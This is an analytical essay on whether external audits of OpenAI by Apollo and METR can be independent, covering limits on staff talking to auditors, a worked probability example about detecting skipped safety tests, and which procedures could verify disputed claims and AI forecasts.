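Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an inquiry isn't independent if its subject has the final say over so much of it. Neither Mother Jones nor the Journal is disinterested, since the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI and the Journal's owner has a licensing deal with it. But the complaint about access is based on terms that the evaluators published themselves. Mother Jones also points out that the team investigating the July attack spent six days on site and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although it considered them much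 less reliable than people. More access wouldn't have helped much without more time or more people to read the material.

Companies have long had final approval over what evaluators publish. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. That is tolerable if a company removes trade secrets, but less so if it removes the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular request breaks that rule.

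### Can staff talk to the auditors?

The most important restriction is on conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything substantial. An engineer who isn't on the list and wants to report that her manager skipped a test would have to do it with OpenAI's knowledge.

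Demanding confirmation has some merit, since courts also exclude a lot of secondhand testimony. But a court doesn't let one party decide which of its employees the other side may speak to. Wang told her followers that she worries employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak says colleagues have already told him they are afraid to talk to third parties.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose five people know about a skipped test, and each independently has a chance $p$ of telling the evaluators. The chance that the evaluators hear about it is

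$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

With $p$ at 20%, this comes to 67%. If only one of the five is on the approved list and the dismissals have cut the chance that she would talk to 10%, it falls to 10%. If a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that a test was skipped, learning that the evaluators had heard of nothing should lower that to about 8% in the first case, but only to 18% in the second. A clean report is therefore very weak evidence that no test was skipped when nobody dares talk to the evaluators, though it might still be excellent on what the logs contain.

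METR would make an awkward judge of the October dismissals because it has since hired Greenblatt and its own dealings with Korbak are part of the dispute. The Safety and Security Committee is better placed because the researchers addressed their letter to it and it oversees safety and security practices across the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation, it now includes Paul Christiano. The committee is part of OpenAI, so outsiders would have to take its word for some things. But it could say whether Wang's request to the IT department exists, and whether Balesni had permission, without revealing anything about a model.

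### Matching the claim to the procedure

Disputes over what former staff observed are the easiest to settle, because a skipped test or a broken promise leaves records. Evaluators can check recent observations in weeks if the company cooperates. A court can look into older ones, even against the company's will. A hearing is mainly useful for getting a company to commit to an answer that someone else can check later.

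Reports of other people's beliefs are harder to verify. Verifying Coxon's claim that executives express fear in private would require messages from the time, which a lawsuit might happen to uncover. An evaluator based at the lab could survey staff anonymously, though under terms like Apollo's, OpenAI might have to confirm the results before anyone could publish them.

Establishing a company's motives requires a comparison, such as how it treated two employees who did the same thing, or what it did before and after a rival's launch. Courts are used to making such comparisons, while hearings mostly produce denials. Once the facts are established, readers can judge for themselves whether any of the conduct was reckless.

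None of these procedures can test a forecast, because even a court order would only produce more forecasts. Cross-examination could show that a forecaster was careless or didn't believe what he said, but his forecast could still be right. A hearing could at least record forecasts in a form that people can score later. Menin asked for the probability of the worst case, which is a poor choice for this purpose because nobody would be left to score the answers if it happened. She could have asked each company how likely it was that AI would do most of the company's research by the end of 2027, then invited them all back after that date to compare their answers with what happened.

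Evaluators can narrow the dispute a little. Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding depend heavily on how much AI speeds up the work today, which someone with access to a lab's projects and staff could measure. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace was a start. A better measurement would narrow the range of dates, but forecasters would still have to guess how fast the speed-up will grow next year.
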